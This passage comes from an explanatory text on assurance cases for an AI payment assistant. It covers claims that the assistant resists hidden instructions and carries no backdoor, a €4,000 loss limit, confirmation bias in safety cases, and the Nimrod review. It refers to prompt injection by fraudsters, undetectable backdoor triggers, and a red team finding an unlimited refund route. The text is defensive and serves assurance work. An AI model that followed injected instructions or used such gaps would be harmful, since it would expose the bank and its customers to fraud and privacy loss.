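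| The assistant seldom follows hidden instructions | An attack trial with a stated budget | A better attacker may succeed | Very large: failed attacks are almost the only evidence |
| The model has no backdoor | Records of its training and delivery | The trainer may have been dishonest | Very small: testers do not know the trigger |
| The installed version is the one assessed | Version records and daily test requests | The model's host may change it without notice | Moderate: repeated attacks may reveal a change |

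The limit on losses depends mainly on the first two claims. A fraudster who finds a reliable prompt injection disproves the fourth claim, but he still cannot obtain more than €4,000 as long as the payment code works and the clerks do their jobs. The supplier has therefore made the case for this limit less dependent on the weakest evidence. Privacy is harder to protect in this way, because a clerk who notices a leaked record two days later cannot retrieve it.

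### Confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want the product approved, so they may look for supporting evidence and neglect the rest. Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist at MIT, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who set out to prove it safe are likely to overlook hazards.

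A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the case largely as paperwork to confirm this.

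Supporters of assurance cases reply that the Nimrod case was a bad one and that a better method would have exposed its gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby would make the search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, part of the work, so that a case with no recorded doubts looks unfinished. This should help, but writers who want approval can fill the list with doubts that are easy to answer. An independent reviewer is a stronger safeguard, provided that the supplier cannot choose or dismiss the reviewer.

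Another reply is that checklists and test reports suffer from the same bias, and that an assurance case at least exposes its reasoning to criticism. It does so only if critics can read it. The Nimrod review could identify the errors because it had access to the documents, but banks have often withheld the reports behind their payment certificates.

The insurer could use Leveson's criticism to improve the case by giving a second team the same documents and paying it for every serious flaw it finds in the argument and every successful attack. That team might discover that refunds go through a separate program with no daily limit, and the supplier would then have to correct the €4,000 claim before the certifier accepted it.
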